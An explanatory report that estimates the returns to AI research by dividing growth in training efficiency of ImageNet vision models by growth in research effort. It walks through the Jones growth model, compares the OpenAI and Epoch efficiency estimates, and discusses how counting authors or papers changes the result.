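# Estimating the returns to AI research from efficiency gains in computer vision

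## What the returns exponent means and how two growth rates yield it

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs interpret images. In image recognition, its best-known task, a model learns from a large set of labelled pictures and then names what new pictures show. The computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy has fallen steeply since 2012. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an estimate from the AI company OpenAI that this requirement halved about every 16 months, and one from the research group Epoch that it halved about every nine months. A model that needs half the computation is twice as efficient, so these are also efficiency doubling times.

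Research effort in the field also grew over the same years. Economists have long asked about other technologies how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This number is the returns exponent, r. If r is 2, doubling effort eventually doubles efficiency twice, a fourfold gain. If r is 1, efficiency doubles once, and if r is 0.5, it rises by half a doubling, or about 41%. The number is an exponent because multiplying effort by a factor F multiplies efficiency by F to the power r.

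Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a rough value of r. The result for vision is of interest largely because of what it might imply for AI systems that do AI research themselves. Under certain assumptions, such systems would improve faster and faster if r is above 1, and their progress would slow down if it is below 1.

### The Jones model

Behind the division stands a model of how research turns into progress. In the growth theory of the early 1990s, which followed the economist Paul Romer, an economy's growth rate was proportional to the number of its researchers. Twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the record. Erdil, Besiroglu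 and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, write the resulting equation as follows:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

A is the output series, which measures progress. For vision it is training efficiency, which doubles whenever the computation needed for a given accuracy halves. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A at a given moment. I is the input series, which measures research effort in people, papers or money. Theta is a constant that accounts for the units, and it drops out of everything that follows.

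Lambda describes how strongly the current rate of progress responds to more research effort. If lambda is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value because researchers duplicate one another's work and cannot always split a problem into parts, an effect called "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets lambda at 0.75 in a calculation for the whole economy and cites work by Jones and Williams that suggests it exceeds 0.5. At 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises the current rate of progress by 68%.

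Beta describes how quickly further progress gets harder as A rises, which is commonly explained by researchers finding the easy ideas first. If beta is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can sustain. If beta is 0, past progress doesn't affect that rate, and with lambda at 1 the equation reduces to Romer's. The returns exponent, r = lambda / beta, is high where extra researchers add a lot or where progress gets harder slowly.

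*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known application of this framework. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity is constant in Romer's model, but it fell in almost every case the paper examined. For example, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the density of computer chips at the same pace.

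### From two growth rates to one exponent

Suppose that efficiency has been growing at a steady exponential rate, as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The left side of the Jones model is then constant, and the right side has to be constant too. A keeps rising, so the factor A^(−beta) keeps shrinking, and effort has to grow just fast enough to make up for it. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_I for that of effort. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

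ln(g_A) = ln(theta) − beta × ln(A) + lambda × ln(I)

Now differentiate with respect to time. The derivative of ln(A) is g_A and the derivative of ln(I) is g_I. Both ln(g_A) and ln(theta) are constant, so their derivatives are zero, which leaves

lambda × g_I = beta × g_A

and therefore r = lambda / beta = g_A / g_I. Erdil and his co-authors call this the naive method and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work. A more neutral name is the ratio estimate.

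Studies of AI progress mostly report doubling times, and the formula gets simpler in that form. A continuous growth rate per year equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time in years. The ln 2 cancels in the division and the fraction turns upside down, since faster growth means a shorter doubling time:

r = input doubling time / efficiency doubling time

If efficiency in a field doubles every 12 months and research effort doubles every 18, their growth rates are 0.69 and 0.46 per year, and r is the ratio of the two, 18 / 12, or 1.5. Over three years, efficiency doubles three times and effort doubles twice. Efficiency therefore rises eightfold while effort rises fourfold, which is consistent with r = 1.5 because 4 to the power 1.5 is 8.

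The r of real technologies varies widely around that value. For the United States economy as a whole, progress means growth in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil and colleagues put its growth from 1948 to 2014 at 1.41% per year, against 5.15% for research inputs, which makes r about 0.27. (Bloom and his co-authors get about 0.32, using a variant of the method with lambda fixed at 1.) Computer chips have a much higher r. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports that chip density doubles about every two years while research productivity falls by 6.8% per year. When a technology advances at a constant rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises, so effort in semiconductors doubled about every ten years. Dividing that ten-year doubling time by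 the two-year doubling time for density gives an r of 5.

A faster fall in research productivity does not necessarily mean poorer returns to research. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy at large, where it fell by 5.3% per year, but chips had the better returns. The working paper estimates beta at 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the economy. Productivity fell faster in chips because firms expanded their research quickly, and that research produced a great deal of progress. The model predicts falling research productivity in any field with a positive beta and growing effort, whether r is above or below 1.

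### Why 1 is the threshold

So far effort has come from outside the model, from universities and firms that hire more people. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computer hardware stays fixed. If each system needs half as much computation to run, the same hardware can run twice as many of them. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, I = k × A for some constant k, and the Jones model becomes

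(1/A)(dA/dt) = theta × k^lambda × A^(lambda − beta)

How the growth rate changes depends on the sign of lambda − beta. If lambda is larger, the growth rate rises as A rises. If beta is larger, the growth rate falls as A rises. If they are equal, A cancels and the growth rate is constant. Lambda exceeds beta exactly when r exceeds 1, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold in this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same equation and describes growth above the threshold as hyperbolic, meaning that A would reach infinity at a finite date, so in practice the model must stop applying before then.

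A toy example from Eth and Davidson illustrates the three cases. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two systems, and four after the next doubling. Because of diminishing returns, each further doubling requires more papers. In the Jones model with lambda at 1, the number required grows by a factor of 2^beta from one doubling to the next, which determines the value of r in each case.

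| Returns exponent r | Papers needed for the first, second and third doubling | Systems at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.63 | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| about 1.7 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in every row, but the rows differ in whether the number of papers required grows faster or more slowly than the workforce, which doubles each time. In the last row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Physical limits would end this acceleration, as Eth and Davidson acknowledge, though nobody knows how far away those limits are.

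When the exponent r is below 1, progress eventually fades, but it can be fast for some time first. Eth and Davidson also work through a case with r at 0.7, in which the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. In that case, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

Eth and Davidson define r slightly differently, as doublings of software per doubling of *cumulative* research effort. If research effort has long grown at a steady exponential rate, both definitions give the same r, because cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort. In a young field, or one whose growth rate has recently changed, the two rates can differ.

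The threshold of 1 assumes that effort rises in proportion to A. If doubling A enlarged the effective workforce by only half, r would have to exceed about 1.7 for progress to accelerate. Proportionality is a natural assumption for efficiency in running a model, where savings translate directly into more copies. But the vision estimates measure efficiency in training, where savings allow a developer to train a more capable model on the same hardware. How many extra researchers a more capable model is worth is unknown, and Chan and colleagues themselves call the assumption of a linear relation potentially questionable.

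The historical exponent also differs from the one that governs the feedback loop. Some of the effort behind past progress was computing power for experiments, which a growing population of AI researchers on fixed hardware would not increase. An r computed from growth in both researchers and computing power therefore overstates the returns to adding researchers alone, whether human or AI.

### What the division takes for granted

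The derivation started from steady growth, but a field does not have to start there. If research effort grows at a constant rate g_I, the growth rate of efficiency converges on lambda × g_I / beta from above or below. When efficiency grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than new researchers can compensate, so growth slows. When it grows more slowly, growth speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example in which the number of researchers grows by 4% per year, lambda is 0.75 and beta is 2.4, which leads to productivity growth of 1.25% per year.

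Convergence takes time, however. Close to the steady rate, the remaining gap halves in a period equal to the input doubling time divided by lambda. If effort doubles every 18 months, that period is 18 months when lambda is 1 and three years when lambda is 0.5. The two vision estimates cover seven and ten years, so a change in the growth of effort during or shortly before those years could still distort the result. If effort had just begun to grow faster, efficiency growth would not yet have caught up and the ratio would understate r. A low lambda makes the problem worse, and Erdil and his co-authors warn that the ratio can mislead in that case.

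The input series must also measure the effort that produced the progress. If effort in the earlier example really doubled every 18 months but the chosen series doubled every 24, the estimate would be 2 instead of 1.5. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could defensibly count either the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it yields a lower r.

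Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases, but gave up because they did not know how to build a research series that captured all the work behind it. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Image recognition has a milder version of this problem, since some of the ideas that made vision models more efficient to train may have come from people who did not work on vision.

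The calculation also assumes that r is constant over the whole period, an assumption that can fail, as medical research shows. In the cancer data that Bloom and colleagues collected, the years of life saved per publication rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, so ideas seem to have become easier to find before they became harder to find. A single ratio for those three decades would average over both trends. A past value of r also cannot be assumed to hold indefinitely because, as Chan and his co-authors note, the physical limits of computation mean that r must eventually drop below 1.

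Even if all of these conditions hold, the division yields only the ratio lambda / beta, not the value of either parameter. An r of 1.5 is equally consistent with a lambda of 1 and a beta of 0.67, or a lambda of 0.6 and a beta of 0.4. More data of the same kind would not help, because when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, their logarithms both follow straight lines, and no statistical procedure can distinguish a weak response to effort in an easy field from a strong response in a hard one. The American productivity figures come close to this extreme. They cover 67 years, but the two series are so strongly correlated (0.974) that Erdil and his co-authors estimate they are equivalent to about three independent observations for separating lambda from beta.

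The ratio of lambda to beta, r, determines whether self-driven progress speeds up or slows down. How quickly it does so depends on the difference between lambda and beta, which the ratio doesn't determine. Chan and colleagues use a lambda of 1.40 and a beta of 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If both parameters were halved, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take about 87% as long as the last. Two fields with the same returns exponent and the same historical growth rates could therefore accelerate at very different speeds.

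## How fast vision models came to need less compute

The doubling times of 16 and nine months come from two papers that took different approaches. At OpenAI, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained well-known vision models from scratch and measured how much computation each needed to reach a fixed accuracy (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). At Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead used published results for more than a hundred models to estimate statistically how much computation better methods had saved (*Algorithmic progress in computer vision*).

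Both papers use ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of separate test images for which a model's best guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among its five best guesses. Both papers start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition with a top-5 error rate of 16.4%. The winner two years earlier, which used an older technique, had an error rate of 28.2%, according to *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). Most teams that entered after 2012 used neural networks.

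### Retraining models to the accuracy of AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown measured how the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell. Papers in the field usually report a new accuracy record without considering the compute used. The target was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, roughly what their own copy of AlexNet achieved (the original paper had reported 83.0%). They trained 15 models, including AlexNet, mostly using public code and its suggested settings. They got the figures for a sixteenth model, EfficientNet, from its developers.

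The computation needed to train a model is the number of operations per image, times the number of images in the training set, times the number of passes through the set before the model reaches the target. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, while EfficientNet took four at 0.39 billion. EfficientNet therefore needed about 22 times fewer passes and half as many operations per image, or 44 times less computation overall.

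Six of the 16 models set a record for the least computation when they appeared. Their dates come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list that accompanied the paper.

| Model | Date | Total saving relative to AlexNet | Saving from fewer passes | Saving from fewer operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
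| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

The other ten models don't affect the result. One of them, VGG-11, is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained but needs more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The record improved unevenly, by a factor of 2.6 between September 2014 and April 2017 and then by almost a factor of 2 in under three months.

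A 44-fold saving over seven years is 5.46 halvings, or one every 15.4 months. That rounds to 15, but Hernandez and Brown report 16 and don't show how they calculated it. The dates in OpenAI's list run from 1 June 2012 to 28 May 2019, which confirms the seven years, although one table in the paper gives six. They probably fitted a trend to all the records, since a least-squares line through the logarithms of the six savings gives 15.8 months. The difference hardly matters, because 15.4 months corresponds to a growth rate of 0.54 per year and 16 months to 0.52.

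Choices about training matter more. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and that stopping there would have reduced the saving from 44 times to 30. The doubling time would then be about 17 months. They also changed the learning rate, which controls how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of images. Under the standard schedule, the rate drops tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the newer models reached the target at exactly pass 31. Lowering it smoothly instead often made the models look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful difference in their final accuracy. EfficientNet's four passes also come from a run with a shortened warm-up phase. Such adjustments are reasonable, because the newer models were not designed to reach a low accuracy quickly. But they make the factor of 44 uncertain by perhaps a factor of two,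 which would put the doubling time anywhere from 13 to 19 months.

Some of the reduction in compute also came from choosing a model of the right size. ResNet-50, a popular network from 2015, is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling it down made it 2.1 times as efficient at reaching that level. Hernandez and Brown credit the remaining gains to several design ideas, including normalising the signals inside the network and, for EfficientNet, searching automatically over possible designs.

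To test whether the target accuracy affected the result, they repeated the comparison at the level of ResNet-50, a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They report a tenfold saving and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the 16 months from the first comparison. But a tenfold saving over the four years they give would mean a doubling time of 14 months. OpenAI's list also gives the saving as tenfold, but the amounts of computation listed next to it, 17 and 0.75 units, differ by a factor of 23. Because the comparison involves only two models and its figures are inconsistent, it is weak evidence that the rate is the same at higher accuracies.

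Hernandez and Brown believe their method understates progress. It measures gains only after AlexNet, so it omits the gain from AlexNet itself, which reached an accuracy that earlier methods could have matched only with far more computation, if at all. It also excludes savings from less precise arithmetic and from software that uses chips more efficiently.

The paper also has figures for how efficiently finished models run, which determines how many copies fit on given hardware. In 2017 a version of ShuffleNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times less computation per image, so efficiency had doubled about every 15 months over five years. Matching ResNet-50's accuracy came to take a tenth of the computation in three and a half years, a doubling every 13 months. Each figure compares just two models. Hernandez and Brown cautiously conclude that the computation needed for training and for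 running models might fall at similar rates.

### Fitting an equation to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu's data set has 124 models and builds on one that Thompson and colleagues compiled. For each model it records the top-1 accuracy, the year, the number of training images and the computation used in training. The computation is usually an estimate, because most papers don't report it. Erdil and Besiroglu either counted operations, much as Hernandez and Brown did, or multiplied the training time by the speed of the hardware, often assuming the hardware ran at 30% of its peak. Such estimates can differ even for a famous model. For AlexNet, Erdil and Besiroglu use 4.7 × 10^17 operations, while Hernandez and Brown's figure comes to about 2.7 × 10^17.

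Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for computation and one for data. Leaving out random noise, it is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = a_0 + a_year × (year − 2012) + a_compute × ln(compute)

D = b_0 + b_year × (year − 2012) + b_data × ln(images)

P is the top-1 accuracy. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. C is effective compute and D is effective data, with both inputs measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. C and D each rise with the amount of the input and, through the "year" terms, with the publication date. The equation resembles the scaling laws for language models, in which errors shrink as a power of compute and data.

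AlexNet is the simplest case because its logarithms and year terms are all zero. The fitted values are 0.889 for a_0 and 1.783 for b_0, so σ(C) is 0.71 and σ(D) is 0.86. Their product is 0.61, compared with AlexNet's actual accuracy of about 0.63. Each term also sets a ceiling on accuracy. According to the equation, a model built with 2012 methods and trained on AlexNet's images could not exceed 86% accuracy, however much computation it used.

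Efficiency appears nowhere in the data. Erdil and Besiroglu infer it from the fact that later models are more accurate than earlier ones with similar computation and data. One year of progress adds a_year, or 0.159, to effective compute. Doubling the actual computation adds a_compute × ln 2, which is 0.154 × 0.693, or 0.107. A year of better methods is thus worth about one and a half doublings of computation, and the doubling time is

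ln 2 × a_compute / a_year = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months

The published figure of nine months is slightly longer because it is an average. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to many random resamples of their data, a technique called bootstrapping, and the mean doubling time across these fits was 8.95 months. A few fits with very long doubling times raise the mean, because no doubling time can fall below zero to balance them.

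#### Saving computation and saving data

The equation has two year terms because a new method can get more out of either a given amount of computation or a given set of images. The first kind of gain raises C and helps most where computation is scarce, while the second raises D and helps most where images are scarce. The fit can separate the two only because the sample contains different mixtures of computation and images, with some models trained on ImageNet alone and others on much larger collections. Extra passes over the same images count as computation, so the reduction in passes that Hernandez and Brown observed would be a saving of computation here.

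Nearly all the measured progress reduced the computation that models needed. The estimate of b_year is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, which is consistent with no progress in using images more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much different causes contributed to the gains in accuracy from one well-known model to another. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, 60% of the gain came from methods that save computation, 5% from methods that save data, and 35% from additional computation. Over longer spans, more of the gain came from increases in computation and data, as developers trained much larger models on more images.

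The nine-month figure covers only savings in computation. If methods also came to use data even slightly better, the computation needed to reach a given accuracy on a given set of images fell a little faster than that.

#### Why the interval is so wide

The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, a sevenfold range. It is this wide partly because the doubling time is a ratio whose denominator, a_year, is uncertain. The interval for a_year is 0.028 to 0.212, and values near the lower end produce very long doubling times. The coefficient is hard to estimate because newer models generally used both more computation and better methods, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to their accuracy.

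The data set is also small and noisy, and several different sets of coefficients fit it about equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu report that one of these alternative sets fit best in 2% to 5% of the resamples. A 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the results at each end, so those few cases can greatly affect its endpoints. To stabilise the fit, they added assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero. Without these assumptions, about 5% of the resamples gave unrealistic values for the effect of data.

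The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about whether methods improved at a constant rate, which the equation assumes. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against reading their result as evidence that the rate was constant. They had too few models from the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year.

### Why the two estimates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu describe their result as consistent with Hernandez and Brown's, and their interval includes the earlier estimate of 16 months, so some of the gap could be chance. But Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, a forecasting tool, gives an 80% interval for the vision estimate that starts at 0.244 orders of magnitude per year, a doubling time of about 15 months. Hernandez and Brown's figure falls just outside that interval. The difference compounds over time. Halving the computation needed every nine months for seven years would reduce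 it by a factor of about 650, whereas Hernandez and Brown measured a factor of 44.

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference between their estimate and Hernandez and Brown's mainly to the choice of target accuracy. Hernandez and Brown used a single level that a model had already reached in 2012. Adding computation makes such a level easy to reach, so better methods appear to contribute little. If the target were close to today's best accuracy, early methods might have needed almost unlimited computation, and nearly all the progress would appear to come from better methods. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fit a single rate of improvement to models across the whole range of accuracy.

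Their own appendix suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It lists the halving times that they estimate for different top-1 accuracies:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

Higher accuracy targets give faster rates, but most of the variation comes from the last row, where accuracy is close to the ceiling that the data term imposes and older methods need enormous amounts of computation. The first row is more relevant to the gap between the papers because its target is near AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu still estimate a halving time of less than eight months at that level, half of what Hernandez and Brown measured. If the target were the only difference between the papers, the two figures should roughly agree.

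A better explanation may be that new methods save more computation in large models than in small ones. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this possibility, though they don't offer it as a reason for the gap. They cite an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy limited a miniature vision transformer, a newer type of network, to the computation used by a network from 1989, and it performed poorly. Reaching AlexNet's accuracy takes little computation by later standards, so Hernandez and Brown would have missed savings that appear only at larger scales. The fitted equation can't represent this pattern, because a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If large models most influence the fit, the equation will overstate how much small ones gained.

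Erdil and Besiroglu also mention improvements in the software that runs neural networks on graphics chips. Hernandez and Brown used modern software when they retrained AlexNet, so the old model benefited from improvements that its original developers didn't have. But faster software mostly performs the same operations in less time, so it doesn't change the number of operations much. Software improvements should matter mainly for models whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from training time. Under a fixed assumption about how well the hardware was used, a model that trained faster because of better software would seem to have needed less computation.

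The two series also cover different periods. Hernandez and Brown's ends in May 2019, while Erdil and Besiroglu's covers the decade to 2022, and most of its models are from the later years. If efficiency grew faster after 2019, the longer series would show a higher rate, but the data are too sparse to tell whether it did.

The two estimates also use different samples. Hernandez and Brown follow the most efficient model at each date, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu fit a line through typical published results, with at most three models from any paper. Erdil and Besiroglu also exclude retrained versions of earlier models and models produced by automated design search. EfficientNet, the end point of Hernandez and Brown's 16-month trend, owes much of its performance to such a search. But including it makes little difference, since the doubling time is 15.7 months if the trend from AlexNet ends at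 ShuffleNet v2 instead.

A third estimate lies between the two. Thompson and colleagues related the error rates of ImageNet models to their computation and added a time trend, which implied that three years of better methods reduced error as much as a tenfold increase in computation, equivalent to efficiency doubling every 10.8 months. They measured the computation for a single pass through the network, which reflects the compute needed to run a model more than the compute needed to train it. They suspected that the time trend might apply less to cutting-edge models. Because Erdil and Besiroglu extended the same data set and used a similar approach, the similarity of the two results does not independently confirm a fast rate.

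Hernandez and Brown's measurement is the stronger evidence for how much compute it takes to reproduce a 2012 result, since they trained nearly all the models and counted the operations. It is of little use for larger and more accurate models, which received most of the research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate also applies to those models, but it depends on the form of an equation and on a small set of rough data.

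### Growth rates and later evidence

The table converts the doubling times into the growth rates that enter the calculation of r.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, training | 16 months | 0.52 | 1.7 times |
| Hernandez and Brown, running | 15 months | 0.55 | 1.7 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, one pass through the network | 10.8 months | 0.77 | 2.2 times |
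| Erdil and Besiroglu, training | 9 months (4 to 25) | 0.92 (0.33 to 2.1) | 2.5 times |

The choice between the two training estimates changes r by a factor of 1.8.

Other papers express the same rates in different units. Erdil and Besiroglu convert the 16-month doubling time into compounded growth of 68.2% per year, which equals a continuous rate of 0.52. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the vision estimate at 0.4 orders of magnitude per year, which becomes 0.92 when multiplied by ln 10 (2.303). Erdil and Besiroglu's paper also supports a slightly higher number, since it estimates the growth rate of effective compute, a_year / a_compute, at 1.01 per year. The two numbers differ because the 0.92 comes from converting the average doubling time, which doesn't give the average growth rate.

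Several features of ImageNet research could distort these rates. Some models in Erdil and Besiroglu's sample learned from images outside ImageNet, and if the data term doesn't capture the full benefit, the estimated gains from better methods will include the rest. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, acknowledges that they counted only the final training run, so the savings look too large where developers used a lot of computation for tuning or searching for a design. Researchers also compared their models on the same test images for years, so some of the later models' accuracy may come from fitting the peculiarities of those images, which would make progress seem faster than it was.

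No newer estimate of the same kind seems to exist for vision. OpenAI invited researchers to submit more efficient models to its public list, but as of early 2025 it had not updated the list since 1 June 2020. *Which Transformer to Favor* (2023) compares many vision transformers on speed, memory and accuracy, and argues that no single number can capture efficiency. It looks for the best trade-offs among existing models and doesn't estimate a rate of improvement.

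The closest successor to Erdil and Besiroglu's work, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), finds that effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is close to the vision result, but it comes from a different field, so it can't establish how fast vision models improved. Researchers still use the older vision figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools it with three other estimates of efficiency growth and notes that such estimates differ by as much as a factor of ten.

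## Counting research effort in vision: papers, authors and spending

Calculating r also requires the growth rate of the research effort behind these gains. Unlike efficiency, research effort has no natural unit. It includes people's time, the computing power they use for experiments and ideas they borrow from other fields, and no single record covers all of it. Estimates for vision therefore use proxies, usually the number of people who publish in the field or the number of papers they write. The choice of proxy greatly affects the measured growth rate. One count of vision authors doubled about every 13 months, while a broader count of vision articles took about four years to double.

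### Authors

Erdil and colleagues count unique authors of vision papers in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, so someone who publishes five papers counts once. They include only papers tagged both "computer vision" and "deep learning". The second tag makes a large difference because computer vision is much older than deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), which took over the field after AlexNet. The author count is a proxy for labour alone. It leaves out computing power and gives the head of a large laboratory the same weight as a student who helped with one project.

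OpenAlex's *Concepts (deprecated)* describes the source of the tags, a scheme of about 65,000 subjects in six levels from broad to narrow, which the index inherited from a discontinued Microsoft database. A machine-learning classifier scored each work for each subject, using the work's title, abstract and other details. OpenAlex attaches a subject to a work if the score is at least 0.3, along with every broader subject above it in the hierarchy, even those that scored zero. A paper can therefore count as computer vision because it scored at least 0.3 for a narrower topic listed under vision.

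Erdil and colleagues use an efficiency doubling time of nine months for vision from 2012 to 2022, and they get an r of 1.45 by dividing the growth rates. Since r is the input doubling time divided by the efficiency doubling time, these figures imply that the number of authors doubled about every 13 months (1.45 × 9). That is a growth rate of 0.64 per year, or an almost 600-fold increase over ten years.

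The same arithmetic gives much slower growth in the older fields that Erdil and colleagues examine. The number of authors doubled about every 8.3 years for SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and every 9.5 years for linear programming, an optimisation method. In reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, the number doubled about every 18 months between 2015 and 2019. Vision grew fastest of the four and is the only one whose definition requires a second, more recent subject.

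Some of this growth was real, since many researchers took up deep learning after 2012. But the number of authors could grow almost 600 times only if it started very small. If 100,000 authors qualified in 2022, only about 170 would have qualified in 2012. Erdil and colleagues define the average growth of an input by its first and last values, so an error in the first value changes the growth rate.

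A classifier that uses titles and abstracts is quite likely to undercount authors in the early years. Few people used the term "deep learning" in 2012, and the classifier could easily miss papers that described the same methods in other words. If it missed half of the relevant authors in 2012 but none in 2022, the true growth rate would be 0.57 per year instead of 0.64, and the doubling time would be nearly 15 months. The same error would have a larger effect over a shorter period, adding about 0.10 to the estimated annual growth rate between 2012 and 2019.

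The choice of years also affects how well the author count fits the efficiency data. Hernandez and Brown's series ends in 2019, and growth from a small base is usually fastest at the start, so the number of authors probably grew faster during their series than the ten-year rate of 0.64 per year. If so, combining that rate with their 16-month efficiency doubling time would understate the growth of effort and overstate r.

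Extending the count to later years would require a new classification, because OpenAlex no longer adds the old tags to new works. It replaced them with topics in 2024, partly because the tags' accuracy was uneven, especially for narrower subjects. Older works keep their tags, so researchers can still reproduce counts for the decade to 2022.

### Papers

Anson Ho (one of Erdil's co-authors) and Parker Whitfill use the same two tags in an analysis for Epoch, but they count papers instead of authors. They reason that researchers who accomplish more also publish more, so counting papers gives those researchers more weight. Their central estimate of r for vision is also above 1.

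The number of papers times the average number of authors per paper equals the number of unique authors times the average number of papers each of them wrote, since both give the total number of authorships. The number of unique authors therefore grows faster than the number of papers if teams get larger, and more slowly if each person writes more papers.

The writer Dror Poleg finds that AI papers in OpenAlex have more authors than they did three decades ago. Suppose that the average number of authors per paper rose from three to 4.5 over ten years, while each person's output stayed the same. The author count would then grow 0.04 per year faster than the paper count. That difference is small next to a growth rate of 0.64, but it would matter for a field that grows by 0.1 or 0.2 per year.

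The amount of work in a paper also varies. If researchers split one project into two papers, the count doubles with no additional effort. The count reflects computing power as well as labour, because a group with more computing power can run more experiments and may finish more papers with the same staff. Growth in compute will therefore raise the number of papers, though nobody knows by how much.

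Researchers use publication data despite these problems because they exist for nearly every field and year. In a 2020 dissertation, Besiroglu, another of Erdil's co-authors, combined such data with results on 93 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Benchmark results mostly measure how well a model performs, not how much computation it needs, so returns estimated from them are not directly comparable with an r for training efficiency.

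### Narrow and broad definitions of the field

Growth is far slower without the "deep learning" requirement. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University estimates that researchers released 427,936 computer vision articles between 2017 and 2022, and that annual output grew by 129% over that period. This is a growth rate of 0.17 per year, with a doubling time of about 50 months.

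AI research as a whole grew more slowly still. According to *Chapter 1* of the AI Index (2024), an annual report from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), AI publications rose from about 88,000 in 2010 to more than 240,000 in 2022, a growth rate of 0.08 per year. Popular Science reported quite different numbers from the 2022 edition, with publications rising from 162,444 in 2010 to 334,497 in 2021.

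| Source | What it counts | Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Authors, computer vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 0.64 | 13 months |
| ETO | Articles, computer vision | 2017–2022 | 0.17 | 4.2 years |
| AI Index, 2024 edition | Publications, all AI | 2010–2022 | 0.08 | 8.3 years |
| AI Index, 2022 edition | Publications, all AI | 2010–2021 | 0.07 | 10.6 years |

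The two editions of the AI Index report similar growth rates, although their publication counts for 2010 differ by almost a factor of two. A database that consistently covers more journals or languages has a higher total, but does not necessarily grow faster. The boundaries of the field matter more for calculating r than the completeness of the database.

The narrow and broad vision counts in the table cover different years, which probably makes them look more similar than they are. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. In the AI Index, it not quite tripled over the twelve years to 2022, so most of the growth must have come towards the end. If vision followed the same pattern, the broad count's growth rate over the whole decade from 2012 would be less than 0.17 per year. Even at 0.17, using the broad count instead of the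 narrow one would multiply r by almost four.

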